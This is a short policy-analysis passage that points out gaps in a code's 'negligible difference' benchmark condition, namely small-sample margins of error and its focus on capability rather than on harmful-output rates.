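The code doesn't give a number for "negligible". If it allowed any difference within the statistical margin of error, developers could meet it more easily by running smaller tests, since a test like the 104-prompt example has a margin of about 8 points. The word "negligible" presumably rules this out, but each developer still has to choose a figure. The benchmark condition also concerns a model's capabilities, not how often it produces harmful outputs. A release with the same capabilities and a higher harmful-output rate would meet that condition, so only the condition about known differences could disqualify it.
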